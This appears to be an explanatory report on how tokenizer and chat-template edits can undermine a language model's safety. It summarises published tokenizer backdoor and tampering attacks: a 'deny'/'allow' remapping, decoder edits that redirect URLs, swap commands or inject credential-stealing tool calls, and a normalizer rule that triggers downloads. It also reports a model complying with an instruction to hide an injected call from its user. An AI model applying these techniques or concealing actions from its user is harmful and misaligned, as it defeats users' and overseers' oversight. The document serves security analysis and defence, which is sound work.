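# How changes to a tokenizer can alter the safety behavior of a language model

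## What a tokenizer does and how safety behavior comes to depend on it

A tokenizer converts text into the integers a language model works on, and converts the model's output integers back into text. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a sequence of tokens continues. Tokens are strings such as whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and each has a number called its token identifier. The vocabulary is the table that pairs each token's text with its identifier. Developers usually fix this table before training the model and then leave it unchanged, often for years and across many descendant models.

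Safety behavior means, roughly, that a model refuses harmful requests and follows its developer's rules. Training puts this behavior in the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output), not in the tokenizer, which is a separate component. But the weights receive text only as integers produced by the tokenizer. When a model learns to refuse a request, it learns to refuse certain sequences of integers and sequences that resemble them, so its refusals depend on the tokenizer.

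### From text to identifiers and back

"Hello world" is a convenient example because Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) gives its real identifiers for SmolLM3-3B, a small open chat model. Hugging Face is a company that hosts openly released models and maintains Transformers, a software library for running them.

The text may first pass through a normalizer, which can be set to standardize it by lower-casing letters, stripping accents or replacing several Unicode spellings of a character with a single form. This step is optional. Hugging Face's *Components* lists the splitting algorithm as the only part a tokenizer must have. SmolLM3's tokenizer keeps the capital H of "Hello", but a lower-casing normalizer would remove the capitalization, and no later step could restore it.

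Next, a pre-tokenizer cuts the text into chunks, "Hello" and " world", with the space attached to the front of the second. The splitting algorithm then breaks each chunk into tokens from the vocabulary. Both chunks are common enough to have their own entries, so the result is two tokens, with the identifiers 9906 and 1917. A post-processor can then add reserved tokens, such as one that marks the start of the text.

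The model does no arithmetic on the number 9906. It uses the number to pick a row from a matrix, E_in, that has one row per token. Row 9906 is the embedding of "Hello", meaning the learned vector through which the model represents that token. The layers of the network transform the vectors for the whole sequence and produce a final vector h. A second matrix, E_out, also has one row per token, and the score of token j as the next token is a dot product:

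s_j = E_out[j] · h

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k). The software picks a token, appends its identifier to the sequence and runs the network again. Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which is called tied embeddings. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists GPT-2 and Gemma among the models that do this and Llama 3 among those that keep two matrices.

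Finally, a decoder looks up the text for each identifier the model produces, joins the pieces and restores the spaces. It turns 9906 and 1917 into "Hello world".

The weak point is that the network's only link to the word "Hello" is a row number, and a file outside the network pairs that number with the word.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models split text by byte-pair encoding, a data compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) applied to machine translation. Translation systems of the time typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle other words well. Byte-pair encoding builds unfamiliar words from learned fragments. For example, the word "lower" never occurs in the paper's toy dictionary, but the method can still write it as "low" plus "er".

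A tokenizer learns the fragments by counting. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses an example corpus with five distinct words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The algorithm starts with single letters, joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and counts again.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
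| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug |

The recount changes the order of the merges. At first, "p" followed by "u" is the second most common pair, with 17 occurrences. But five of those come from "pug", where the "u" is now part of "ug", so the count drops to 12 and the tokenizer merges "u" and "n" next.

The merge rules are the joins in the order the algorithm learned them. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits each word into letters and applies the rules in that order. For example, "bug" becomes "b" and "ug", and "unhug" becomes "un" and "hug". In "mug", the tokenizer replaces the "m" with a placeholder for an unknown character because the corpus had no "m". Byte-level versions avoid this problem by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, which can represent any text. GPT-2, the OpenAI model whose tokenizer many later models copied, uses a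 byte-level version. Its tokenizer has 50,257 entries, which Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* breaks down into 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one reserved token for the end of a text.

A merge adds a longer entry to the vocabulary and keeps the two parts it was built from. The entry "ug" stays after "hug" is added, even if nearly every "ug" in real text is now part of a longer token. Sennrich and colleagues noticed an example in their own data, where every instance of the fragment "safeguar" had merged into "safeguard". Such leftover entries are one source of under-trained tokens, which seldom or never came up in the model's training.

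### One text, many tokenizations

The merge rules yield one split of a given text, but the vocabulary usually permits others. For example, the Llama 3 tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin" (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). A tokenization of a string is any sequence of vocabulary entries that concatenate to form the string. The canonical tokenization is the one the tokenizer normally produces, which in byte-pair encoding is the result of applying the merge rules in order until none applies. Every other tokenization is non-canonical.

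The number of ways to tokenize a text grows exponentially with its length, because each further word multiplies the count. With the ten-entry toy vocabulary above, "un" can be tokenized in two ways and "hug" in three ("hug", "h" plus "ug", or three single letters), so "unhug" can be tokenized in six ways, one of which is canonical.

Byte-pair encoding is deterministic, so a model that uses it learns almost entirely from canonical sequences. An alternative algorithm, Unigram, scores the possible splits by probability and can sample different ones during training. Google's T5 uses Unigram, but Land and Bartolo describe it as uncommon, and every model they tested uses byte-pair encoding.

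All six splits of "unhug" decode to the same five letters, so a person who reads only the decoded text cannot tell which one the model received. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* says a tokenizer should be a bijection, a one-to-one mapping between strings and identifiers, and points out that common loading software does not enforce this. The requirement is sensible for the entries of the vocabulary table, but it cannot hold for whole texts, since "penguin" alone has several token sequences and a lower-casing normalizer gives "Hello" and "hello" the same tokens. A check that encodes a text and decodes it again can therefore pass even when the mapping is not one-to-one.

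### What the files contain

An open model arrives as large weight files plus a few small text files. In the Hugging Face format, which most open models use, the tokenizer's share looks like this:

| File | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| tokenizer.json | Vocabulary, merge rules, normalizer, pre-tokenizer, post-processor, decoder, added tokens |
| tokenizer_config.json | Settings and the list of special tokens; in many repositories also the chat template |
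| chat_template.jinja or chat_template.json | The chat template, where it has a file of its own |
| vocab.json, merges.txt, added_tokens.json, special_tokens_map.json | Older, separate files for parts of the same information |

The layout of tokenizer files has changed over time. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, from January 2026, describe moving added tokens into tokenizer.json and special tokens into tokenizer_config.json, though the library still reads the older files when it loads older tokenizers. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* allows the chat template to be in any of three places. A repository can therefore hold the same information twice, and anyone inspecting it has to know which copy the loading software will use.

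Added tokens are vocabulary entries that someone inserted by hand. Each one not already in the vocabulary gets an identifier at the end of the table, and Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* tells developers to enlarge the embedding matrix to match. By default, the tokenizer does not split added tokens. Control tokens, the reserved tokens that mark structure such as the start of a user's turn, usually enter the vocabulary this way.

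A chat template uses control tokens to write a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat model continues that one sequence and has no separate channel for the system's instructions, the user's message and its own replies. If a user types "Hello world", a typical template puts one marker before the text to open the user's turn, another after it to close the turn, and a third to open the assistant's turn. Without the third marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Formats differ even between models built on the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both derive from Mistral-7B, but one encloses user messages in a pair of instruction markers and the other labels each speaker by role. Because the model can identify speakers only by these markers, a forged marker could make someone else's text appear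 to come from the developer.

A template is also a small program, written in a language called Jinja, with conditions and loops. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* mentions templates of a hundred lines or more. The tokenizer_config.json file can therefore contain logic that determines what the model receives, as well as settings.

The training run that produces the weights does not produce any of these files. Land and Bartolo describe the tokenizer as a separately trained component, typically learned from a smaller dataset than the model's own. Developers can then reuse it in other models. GPT-J and Phi-2, from different developers, both adopted GPT-2's tokenizer. NVIDIA says that hundreds of derivative models may share one tokenizer, and that it usually stays fixed while people retrain the models. An error or a deliberate edit in a tokenizer can therefore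 spread to many derivative models, provided they copy the affected version.

### How safety training comes to depend on the tokenizer

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from a huge corpus. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations that contain the replies they want. In preference training, they raise the probability of replies that people or another model judged better than the alternatives. In red teaming, testers look for requests that still draw harmful replies, and developers can use what the testers find in further training.

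All of this operates on token sequences. Write m for a conversation, τ for the chat template, f for the tokenizer and θ for the weights. The template and tokenizer turn the conversation into the sequence f(τ(m)), and the model assigns a probability to each possible reply:

p_θ(reply | f(τ(m)))

Safety training holds f and τ fixed and adjusts θ to make refusals likely and compliant replies unlikely when m contains a harmful request. If someone later changes the tokenizer or template, θ stays the same, but the weights receive sequences that safety training didn't cover. Whether the model still refuses depends on how well the training generalizes from the old sequences to the new ones.

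Developers of open models know a milder form of this problem well. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* advises matching the template exactly to the training format, and compares this to using the same tokenization as in training. It warns that a mismatch usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation". This advice is about the general quality of a model's answers, and the guide does not measure refusals. Geh and colleagues argue that safety training shifts probabilities mainly around the canonical tokenization. In their tests of three open models, refusals weakened when the same requests were split into tokens in some other ways.

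However, the same work found that models still understand much of a text in non-canonical form, with accuracy falling gradually as the split moves away from the usual one. A model that recognizes a harmful request in unfamiliar tokens may well refuse it too. Safety behavior therefore depends only partly on f and τ, and the size of that dependence for a particular model and change can only be found by measuring it.

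### What counts as a backdoor

In this report, a behavior counts as a backdoor only if someone planted it, a trigger such as a certain phrase or date makes it appear, and it stays hidden in normal use, so that a person who tests the model without the trigger finds nothing wrong. People also use the word more loosely for almost any hidden flaw.

If a model produces nonsense when it sees an undertrained token, the behavior has a trigger and may go unnoticed for years, but it is a fault because nobody planted it. An edit that garbles every answer is deliberate but cruder damage, and the first user will notice it. The requirement that someone planted the behavior is hard to apply in practice because it concerns a file's history, not its contents. An engineer's mistake and a saboteur's edit can leave identical bytes, so only outside evidence (who made the change, when, and through which account)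 can distinguish them.

### Three kinds of access

How much a tokenizer weakness matters depends on who can exploit it. Attackers have the most power if they can write to the tokenizer's files. The owner of a model repository can do this, as can anyone able to alter the copy on the machine that runs the model. NVIDIA stresses that editing these files takes little skill compared with editing weights, because they are human-readable plain text. Loading software also tends to fetch them without the user noticing. An edit affects everyone who uses that copy, which is why file signing is suggested as a defense.

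Far more people can write text that a model will read than can alter its tokenizer. Any chatbot user can, and so can the author of a web page that the model opens while working as an agent. Anyone who attacks the model this way leaves no altered file behind, because the tokenizer still works as its developer built it. The attack relies on weaknesses the tokenizer already had, such as an under-trained token.

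A person can also skip the encoding step and supply token identifiers directly. This is the usual way to produce non-canonical tokenizations, because a byte-pair tokenizer returns the canonical split for any string it receives. A service that accepts only text does not allow this. People who run an open model on their own hardware can do it, but they also have the weights and could retrain the model to stop refusing, so the weakness adds little to what they can already do. It would be more serious in a service that keeps its weights private but accepts token identifiers from users.

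### What the model computes and what the system receives

Someone who can edit the tokenizer or template files can interfere with the network's input or output. On the encoding side, the tokenizer or template produces the wrong token sequence for the text, so the network's reply may be reasonable for the altered input but not for the original message. On the decoding side, the network receives and produces the right identifiers, but the tokenizer's table turns them into the wrong words. The model's computation is unchanged, but the wrong text reaches the user or the program that acts on the output. If that program can make payments or delete records, a decoding error may do as much harm as a model choosing the wrong action.

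The two cases call for different checks. Examining the network's internal computation would not reveal a decoding fault, and a test that reads only the final text may show that something is wrong but not where. NVIDIA makes a related point that logs containing only input and output strings may not be enough to explain odd behavior. The two cases are also separate only within a single turn. Chat software commonly stores the conversation as text and encodes it again each time the user writes, so a reply that the decoder altered in the first turn becomes part of the model's input in the second.

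## Remapped tokens: changing which text an identifier stands for

Remapping a token means editing a tokenizer so that a piece of text has a different identifier from the one it had during training. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the network still treats each identifier as the text it stood for in training. The vectors inside the network can therefore represent different text from what a user types or reads.

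Let E(s) be the identifier that the developer's tokenizer assigns to a vocabulary entry s, and let D(i) be the text it prints for identifier i, so that D(E(s)) = s. E′ and D′ are the same operations after the edit.

Remapping on the encoding side means that E′(s) ≠ E(s) for some entry s, so when the user writes s, the network receives an identifier that it learned as different text, D(E′(s)). Remapping on the decoding side means that D′(i) ≠ D(i) for some identifier i, so when the network produces i, which it learned as D(i), the reader or the receiving program gets D′(i).

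In June 2024, NVIDIA illustrated remapping during both encoding and decoding with the instruction to deny all unauthorized users. The example uses the tokenizer of BERT, a 2018 Google model that analyzes text and does not hold conversations. "Deny" is a single token in its vocabulary. If someone gives that token the identifier for "allow", the network receives an instruction to allow all unauthorized users, even though the user wrote "deny". In the decoding version, the network correctly produces the identifier for "deny", but the tokenizer prints "allow". The example shows only how the sequence of identifiers changes, and the effect on a model's answer is an inference from that.

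The edit in this example leaves traces because two words now share one identifier, and the identifier that used to mean "deny" has no text. When the network produces the shared identifier, the software might print either word. A full swap, in which each word takes the other's identifier, avoids these problems. D′(E′(s)) = s for both words, so encoding and then decoding either word returns the original text.

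A swap also hides part of its own effect. If the user types "deny", the network receives "allow", and a reply that repeats the word is decoded as "deny" again. The mismatch shows only when the output depends on the word's meaning, for instance when the network writes an access rule that uses neither word. NVIDIA similarly notes that an attacker can choose the remapping so that the decoded text matches what the user meant.

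How much text a single edit affects depends on the vocabulary. The BERT tokenizer in the example lower-cases its input, so "Deny" and "deny" share one entry. Byte-level tokenizers usually have separate entries for a common word with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and editing one leaves the others intact. Synonyms also keep their meaning. If a longer instruction says the same thing in several ways, the network would therefore receive a contradictory instruction rather than a cleanly reversed one.

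### A backdoor made without training

Before NVIDIA's illustration, *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) reported measurements of a similar attack. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues described their attack as the first backdoor attack on language models that needs no training. Earlier attackers had to train a model on poisoned examples until it associated a trigger with the behavior they wanted. The new attack replaces the model's tokenizer and leaves the model itself unchanged.

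They used two methods, both of which change how text is encoded. In substitution, the network receives a different word in place of the trigger word. In insertion, it receives the trigger word with extra words before or after it, so that a politician's name, for example, always comes with an insult. They tested both methods on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, finding the names of people and organizations in news text, and translating English into German. The nine models (counting BERT once for each of its two tasks) covered the three main families of splitting algorithm.

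| Task | Models | Method | Success on text with a trigger | Loss on clean text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | Substitution | 78–87% | 0.3–1.2 points |
| Sentiment | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | Insertion | 70–97% | 0.5–4.5 points |
| Finding names | BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT | Substitution | 100% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Finding names | BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT | Insertion | 80–92% | 0.3–4.3 points |
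| Translation | BERT2BERT, mBART50, T5 | Substitution | 100% | None |
| Translation | BERT2BERT, mBART50, T5 | Insertion | 100% | None |

The losses are in each task's usual metric: AUC (how well a classifier separates the classes) for sentiment, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for names, and BLEU (overlap with a human translation) for translation.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The network cannot find a name that the tokenizer has already replaced, which is how Huang and colleagues explain the 100%. In translation, success meant that the planted change appeared in the German sentence while the rest stayed similar. A good translation model will produce that result because it translates the text it receives.

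Sentiment is the more informative test because the rest of the sentence still contains evidence of the reviewer's opinion, which can counteract the altered word. The success rate was lower there, but still high. The success rates are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. On the movie reviews, every rate is a multiple of 1/32, so probably only about 32 test sentences contained a trigger, in which case a single sentence changes the result by about three points. The measure also counts any sentence that received the attacker's label, including any that the original model would have mislabeled anyway.

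Insertion causes losses on clean text because it adds new fragments to the vocabulary, and the tokenizer sometimes uses them when it splits ordinary words. Substitution changes only the entries involved. Inserting three words instead of one increased the damage to clean text in nearly every sentiment test, and the attack often worked slightly less well than with two. This limits how much someone can add to a vocabulary before normal use suffers.

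One of the paper's scenarios is close to a safety failure. A content moderator who does not read German relies on machine translation to review an inflammatory post. The moderator applies the rules correctly but misjudges the post because a remapped tokenizer has made the translation innocent.

Huang and colleagues discuss defenses in a short appendix. Repository hosts could authenticate the people who publish models, which would make it harder to upload a malicious one. Hosts could also run large numbers of test inputs through every upload to look for triggers, but this takes a lot of computing and might not find them. They leave that work to others and do not discuss the easiest check, comparing the tokenizer with the one the original developer released.

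These experiments used small models built for single tasks. None had safety training, so the experiments show that a remapped tokenizer can control a prediction, but not how it would affect a chat model's refusals.

### What followed

Later work mostly pursued the general idea of planting behavior without training. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) treats backdoors without fine-tuning as a separate class, with examples that work through instructions and demonstrations in the prompt. In 2026, several papers turned to the files and metadata around the vocabulary. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describe attacks that hide instructions in chat templates. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) covers wrappers, configuration files and metadata more broadly,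 and *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) deals with tokens that developers copy from one model's vocabulary to another's.

By June 2026, general reference works included the idea. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation alongside malicious model files and compromised adapters, but reports no experiments of its own.

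The closest successor to Huang and colleagues' work is *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), which the AI security company HiddenLayer published in May 2026. Divyanshu tampered with decoding and targeted agents, so that other software would act on the altered output. Each demonstration changed the text of a single vocabulary entry in the tokenizer of Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft.

In one of the three demonstrations, every web address the model wrote led through a server the attacker chose, which could record the request and pass it on, so the user still got the right page. In another, the user asked for a harmless command and the network produced it, but the computer received a destructive one. In the third, each legitimate tool call (a structured request that tells other software to do something) came with an extra one that the network had not produced. A fuller version used the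 extra call to send out stored credentials.

The edit itself doesn't change the network's predictions, but the inputs that result from it can. In the credentials demonstration, the attacker's server replied with an instruction not to mention the extra call, and the model complied, concealing the call from its user. The network received this instruction only because the decoder, which is outside the model, had altered an earlier output.

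The remapping was less well hidden in the demonstration with the substituted command. An identifier decodes to the same text wherever it occurs, so the model's closing message named the destructive command. An attentive user would have noticed, but only after the command had run.

Divyanshu reports demonstrations rather than success rates. This matters less for decoding edits than it would elsewhere, because the altered text appears whenever the network produces the identifier. How often the network does so, and whether the receiving software accepts the result, remains uncertain. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, an analysis for the consultancy ControlPlane, points out that the edits that redirect addresses and add tool calls affect pieces of text that agents write all the time, and that the output remains well-formed. A program that checks only whether a tool call is valid would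 therefore let the altered output through.

The attack applies to three common formats for distributing models. SafeTensors and ONNX models are exposed when software loads their vocabulary through Hugging Face's tokenizer library. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the vocabulary in the model file's metadata. Culafi (2026), in *Hugging Face Packages Weaponized With a Single File Tweak*, adds that the attack depends on modified local files, so it affects only models that people run themselves, not those they use through Hugging Face's inference service. Hugging Face did not respond to Culafi's request for comment.

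Divyanshu also notes that the edit survives further training, because fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary. A developer who fine-tunes a tampered model but takes a fresh copy of the tokenizer from the original source would remove the edit without knowing it was there. Long training on text encoded with the altered table could conceivably teach the network the new pairing, but Divyanshu does not test this, and fine-tuning is usually brief.

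### Changing the text before it reaches the vocabulary

A normalizer rule can have the same effect as remapping tokens, without any change to the vocabulary table. The normalizer rewrites text before the tokenizer looks anything up, so replacing one phrase with another is equivalent to remapping every token in the phrase. A rule can also be more flexible than a vocabulary edit because it can cover a whole phrase instead of a single token.

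In October 2025, Verma and Zhang demonstrated this for the security company Trend Micro in *When Tokenizers Drift*. They altered the normalizer in a copy of TinyLlama, a small open chat model, and set up a customer support chatbot for a store. A second component, the router, read the chatbot's replies and decided which actions to take. With the altered normalizer, a plain "yes" led the system to download the EICAR test file, a harmless file used to check whether antivirus software works. The article's measurements come from a separate experiment on token counts and cost.

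A normalizer runs on input text before it is encoded and does not run when identifiers are decoded, so it can affect a reply only indirectly. Either the network receives altered text and repeats or acts on it, or the software encodes the reply again on its way to the router. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the surrounding system.

The attack depends even more on the router, which carried out any reply that looked like an executable string. Verma and Zhang call this policy naive. A router that accepted only listed actions, or asked for confirmation before a download, would have stopped the attack. The demonstration is good evidence that a changed normalizer can start an unintended action in a badly designed system, but weak evidence about well-designed systems. The extra tool calls in Divyanshu's work are harder to stop because they are in the form that a careful router accepts, although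 a strict limit on which tools the agent may use would still help.

### What happens to safety behavior when the weights do not change

Nobody in these cases trained a model to be less safe. The network computes the same probabilities for the same identifiers, so in one sense its safety behavior has not changed. But users and tools interact with the network through E′, which encodes its input, and D′, which decodes its output, so safe behavior by the network does not guarantee safe behavior by the whole system.

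If the network refuses in a paragraph, a single remapped entry in the decoder's table can spoil a word or reverse one sentence, but the rest of the paragraph is still a refusal. No dangerous answer appears, because the network did not write one and the decoder can add only fixed text that someone put in its table beforehand.

The problem is much worse when the refusal is a single word and a program acts on it. A moderation model may label a message "safe" or "unsafe", and an access system may answer "allow" or "deny", so one vocabulary entry can contain the whole decision. If that entry is edited, the model still selects the token for refusal, but the tokenizer decodes it as different text. Divyanshu lists classification labels among the outputs that an edit can alter.

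Remapping tokens during encoding is a poor way to extract forbidden information. If the word for a dangerous substance reaches the network as the word for a harmless one, the network will probably answer without refusing, but its answer will be about the harmless substance. If someone also swaps the two words during decoding, the printed answer will name the dangerous substance but describe the harmless one. This answer is misleading, and possibly hazardous to anyone who relies on it, but it does not disclose what safety training taught the model to withhold.

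Rules are more vulnerable to remapping than requests are. Suppose an operator instructs a model never to disclose customer records, but "never" reaches the network as "always". A model that faithfully follows its developer's and operator's instructions will then disclose the records because it was told to. Better safety training might not help unless it taught the model to question instructions that look harmful in themselves. Remapping can also make a model refuse for no visible reason, when a harmless word reaches the network as an alarming one.

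These are inferences from the mechanism. There is direct evidence that remapping corrupts actions and predictions, but the claim that it weakens refusals so far rests mostly on argument. None of the four sources (Huang and colleagues, NVIDIA, Divyanshu, and Verma and Zhang) reports how often a safety-trained chat model refuses before and after a remapping. Divyanshu mentions that others have modified tokenizers to change refusals, but gives no results. Verma and Zhang warn that swapping identifiers for control tokens could cause a model to ignore safety instructions, but don't demonstrate it.

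Because remapping leaves the model's weights unchanged, an evaluator who tests those weights with the developer's original tokenizer will get the same safety scores whether or not the deployed copy uses a remapped one.

### Which of these are backdoors

Not all of the published cases are backdoors as defined earlier. Under that definition, someone must have planted the behavior, and it must need a trigger and stay hidden without one.

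| Case | Planted | Trigger | Hidden without the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA: "deny" becomes "allow" | Yes, by assumption | One word | Yes, but the word is common in security rules |
| Huang and colleagues: names | Yes | Chosen names | Yes, with little or no loss on clean text in most tests |
| Huang and colleagues: common adjectives | Yes | Words such as "good" | Barely, since most sets of reviews contain them |
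| Divyanshu: substituted command | Yes | One command | Yes |
| Divyanshu: redirected addresses, extra tool calls | Yes | Almost none: any address or tool call | Only if nobody inspects the addresses or calls |
| Verma and Zhang: altered normalizer | Yes | A plain "yes" | In part, since many conversations contain one |

The attacks on names are the clearest backdoors, because a tester who did not think of the chosen name would find a model that works almost normally. The redirected addresses and extra tool calls are better described as constant tampering, because they affect every use of a function that an agent needs. Someone who watched the network traffic or logged the tool calls would see them on the first day, but they do harm because many people who run agents do neither.

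"Planted" is the easy test here only because the researchers published what they did. The files alone would not settle it.

### Why not simply edit the weights?

An attacker who can rewrite a tokenizer file can often rewrite the weights stored next to it. The tokenizer may seem a minor worry in that case, because changing the weights can do everything a remapping does and more.

Changing a vocabulary entry takes only a text editor, so it requires less skill than planting behavior in weights, which generally takes training data, computing power and enough care not to damage the model's other abilities. The 2024 survey counts these requirements among the drawbacks of attacks that rely on fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues designed their method for attackers who lack the budget for fine-tuning. The gap has not closed, but it has probably narrowed, since fine-tuning a small open model is now fairly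 cheap.

Altering the weights takes more effort than remapping a token, but it can make the behavior depend on context. A vocabulary entry decodes to the same text for every user, on every date and in every conversation. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an agent whose weights contain a hidden tendency to leak data, and argues that such a policy looks like any other capability until the right context appears. An attacker who wanted to target one company on one occasion would do better to alter the weights.

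Tokenizer tampering is, in principle, easier to spot than changes to the weights, because anyone with the original file can compare the two versions and see exactly which entry changed. Comparing weights after fine-tuning may show millions of altered numbers and no indication of what they do. But according to Divyanshu, security checks tend to look for malicious code, leaked secrets and manipulated weights, rather than tokenizer changes. Kasimir Schulz, HiddenLayer's director of security research, told Culafi in May 2026 that no free public scanner existed for this kind of tampering. A check that covers only the weights can even give false reassurance, because it will confirm that they match the original release.

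The objection is strongest on the question of access. NVIDIA describes how an attacker could reach a tokenizer through the online repository, the local folder where software caches downloads, a script that runs when a programmer opens a notebook, or the process that builds a software container. In several of these places, the attacker could also reach the weights. A GGUF file stores the weights and the vocabulary together. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* assumes an attacker who downloads such a file, changes the template and republishes it without touching the weights, but that attacker could change the weights too.

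A person can still sometimes change the configuration and nothing else. A company may take its weights from a locked store but its tokenizer from an upstream project, and NVIDIA warns about tokenizers inherited this way. A reviewer may accept a small change to a text file from a contributor who would not be allowed to replace the weights. If a system verifies the weights before loading them, an attacker who could overwrite both files may avoid detection by changing only the tokenizer. In practice, whether an attack succeeds often depends more on which files somebody checks than on which files the attacker can write to.

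Someone who can edit a model's configuration files may also be able to replace its weights. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) notes that many configuration files contain a field naming the repository that software should fetch the model from, and that an attacker could change this field to name a malicious repository.

Attackers with full control of a repository have had simpler options than altering the weights or the tokenizer. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026) reported on a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and had passed 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its uploader had instead included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines.

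## Adding and removing tokens

Remapping changes which text goes with an existing row of the embedding matrix. Adding a token requires a new row, which neither pretraining nor safety training has adjusted. Removing a token either deletes a row the model learned to use or stops the tokenizer from mapping text to it. Most people add or remove tokens for ordinary reasons, such as making a model cheaper to run in a language that its vocabulary covers badly.

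### Where a new row comes from

A tokenizer built mostly from English text splits words in many other scripts into small pieces, each of which takes computation to process. Vocabulary expansion adds whole words and longer fragments from the new language, so the same text needs fewer tokens. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) expanded the vocabularies of two open chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for seven languages including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. For each language, they built a separate tokenizer and added its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the chat model lacked. The adapted models generated text roughly two to six times as fast in the new languages.

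Each added token needs a new row in both E_in and E_out. A developer could fill these rows with random numbers, but a popular method is to average. The old tokenizer splits the new token's text into n existing tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and the new row is their mean:

E[new] = (E[t₁] + … + E[tₙ]) / n

Because scores are dot products, averaging the pieces' vectors gives the new token an initial score equal to the mean of the pieces' scores. This score cannot exceed the highest of them, so a token added this way won't suddenly dominate the model's output. The average is cruder on the input side because it ignores the order of the pieces.

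Further training then adjusts the rows, and good initial values help a lot. *TokAlign++* (2026), a method for replacing a model's whole vocabulary, cut the loss at the first training step from 9.5 to 4.1 in a switch to Gemma's tokenizer. Assuming the loss is in nats, the usual unit, this is like going from choosing among about 13,000 equally likely next tokens to choosing among about 60.

None of this resembles safety training. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on ordinary web text and removed the chat template because web pages have no user or assistant turns. Suppose a word for a dangerous substance used to reach the network as six fragments and now arrives as one token. The network can learn the token's meaning from web text, but that text gives no examples of refused requests containing the token. The model can refuse such a request only if the layers above process the new token's vector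 similarly enough to the old fragments.

### Refusals before and after expansion

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how often a chat model refuses harmful requests before and after ordinary vocabulary expansion. More generally, *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) calls expansion a "common but ad hoc remedy" and finds limited understanding of when it helps.

The closest evidence comes from tests that Yamaguchi and colleagues ran in the seven new languages. One measured truthfulness, and two measured whether the model gave more probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. The expanded models mostly scored higher than the originals. The exceptions were in truthfulness, where plain expansion lowered one model's score by 14 points. These results are mildly reassuring about toxic text but are weak evidence about refusal, because a model can prefer harmless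 sentences and still explain how to make a weapon. Some of the gain may also come from the models' improved ability in the languages.

Expansion also combines new tokens with more training, and the training alone can do a lot of damage. The same experiment included a version of Qwen2.5 trained on the new text with its old vocabulary. Its score on a test of following instructions in English fell from 0.70 to an average of about 0.37. Someone who compared only the original and expanded models might blame the new tokens for a loss caused by the training.

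Safety scores show a similar effect, though a smaller one. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, trained two OLMo 2 chat models on text in five languages, apparently with the original vocabulary. They then ran a suite of safety tests in English:

| Model | Before training | After full training | After training with protected weights |
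| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.851 | 0.797 | 0.850 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.821 | 0.737 | 0.805 |

The protected versions froze the half of the columns in each weight matrix that mattered most for the model's existing abilities, but still updated every embedding, as full training did. Since the protected 7B model lost almost nothing, the damage seems to have come mainly from changes to the layers rather than to the embeddings. This is a reason to doubt that new embedding rows would be the main problem in an expanded model, although the rows in this case were existing ones that safety training had already shaped.

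Small models can lose much more. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a little fine-tuning on harmless data could undo most of the safety training in some of them, including Gemma-3-1B. Longer training sometimes made models comply with fewer harmful requests, and the suggested reason is that they had become less capable. A refusal test on a model with added tokens would need to account for this, because a model that can no longer write a coherent answer may look safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes related work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on harmless data in new or invented languages weakened safety.

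Teaching a model a new language can weaken its refusals, and nobody seems to know how much the added tokens contribute. To find out, researchers could test refusals in the original model, a copy trained with the old vocabulary and a copy trained with the new one. Yamaguchi and colleagues already built all three in 2024, so the experiment would take fairly little work beyond running the refusal tests.

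### Tokenizer transplant

Training new rows takes data and computing power. A tokenizer transplant avoids this training by calculating the rows from another model, the donor, which already has the tokens. The model that receives the rows is called the base.

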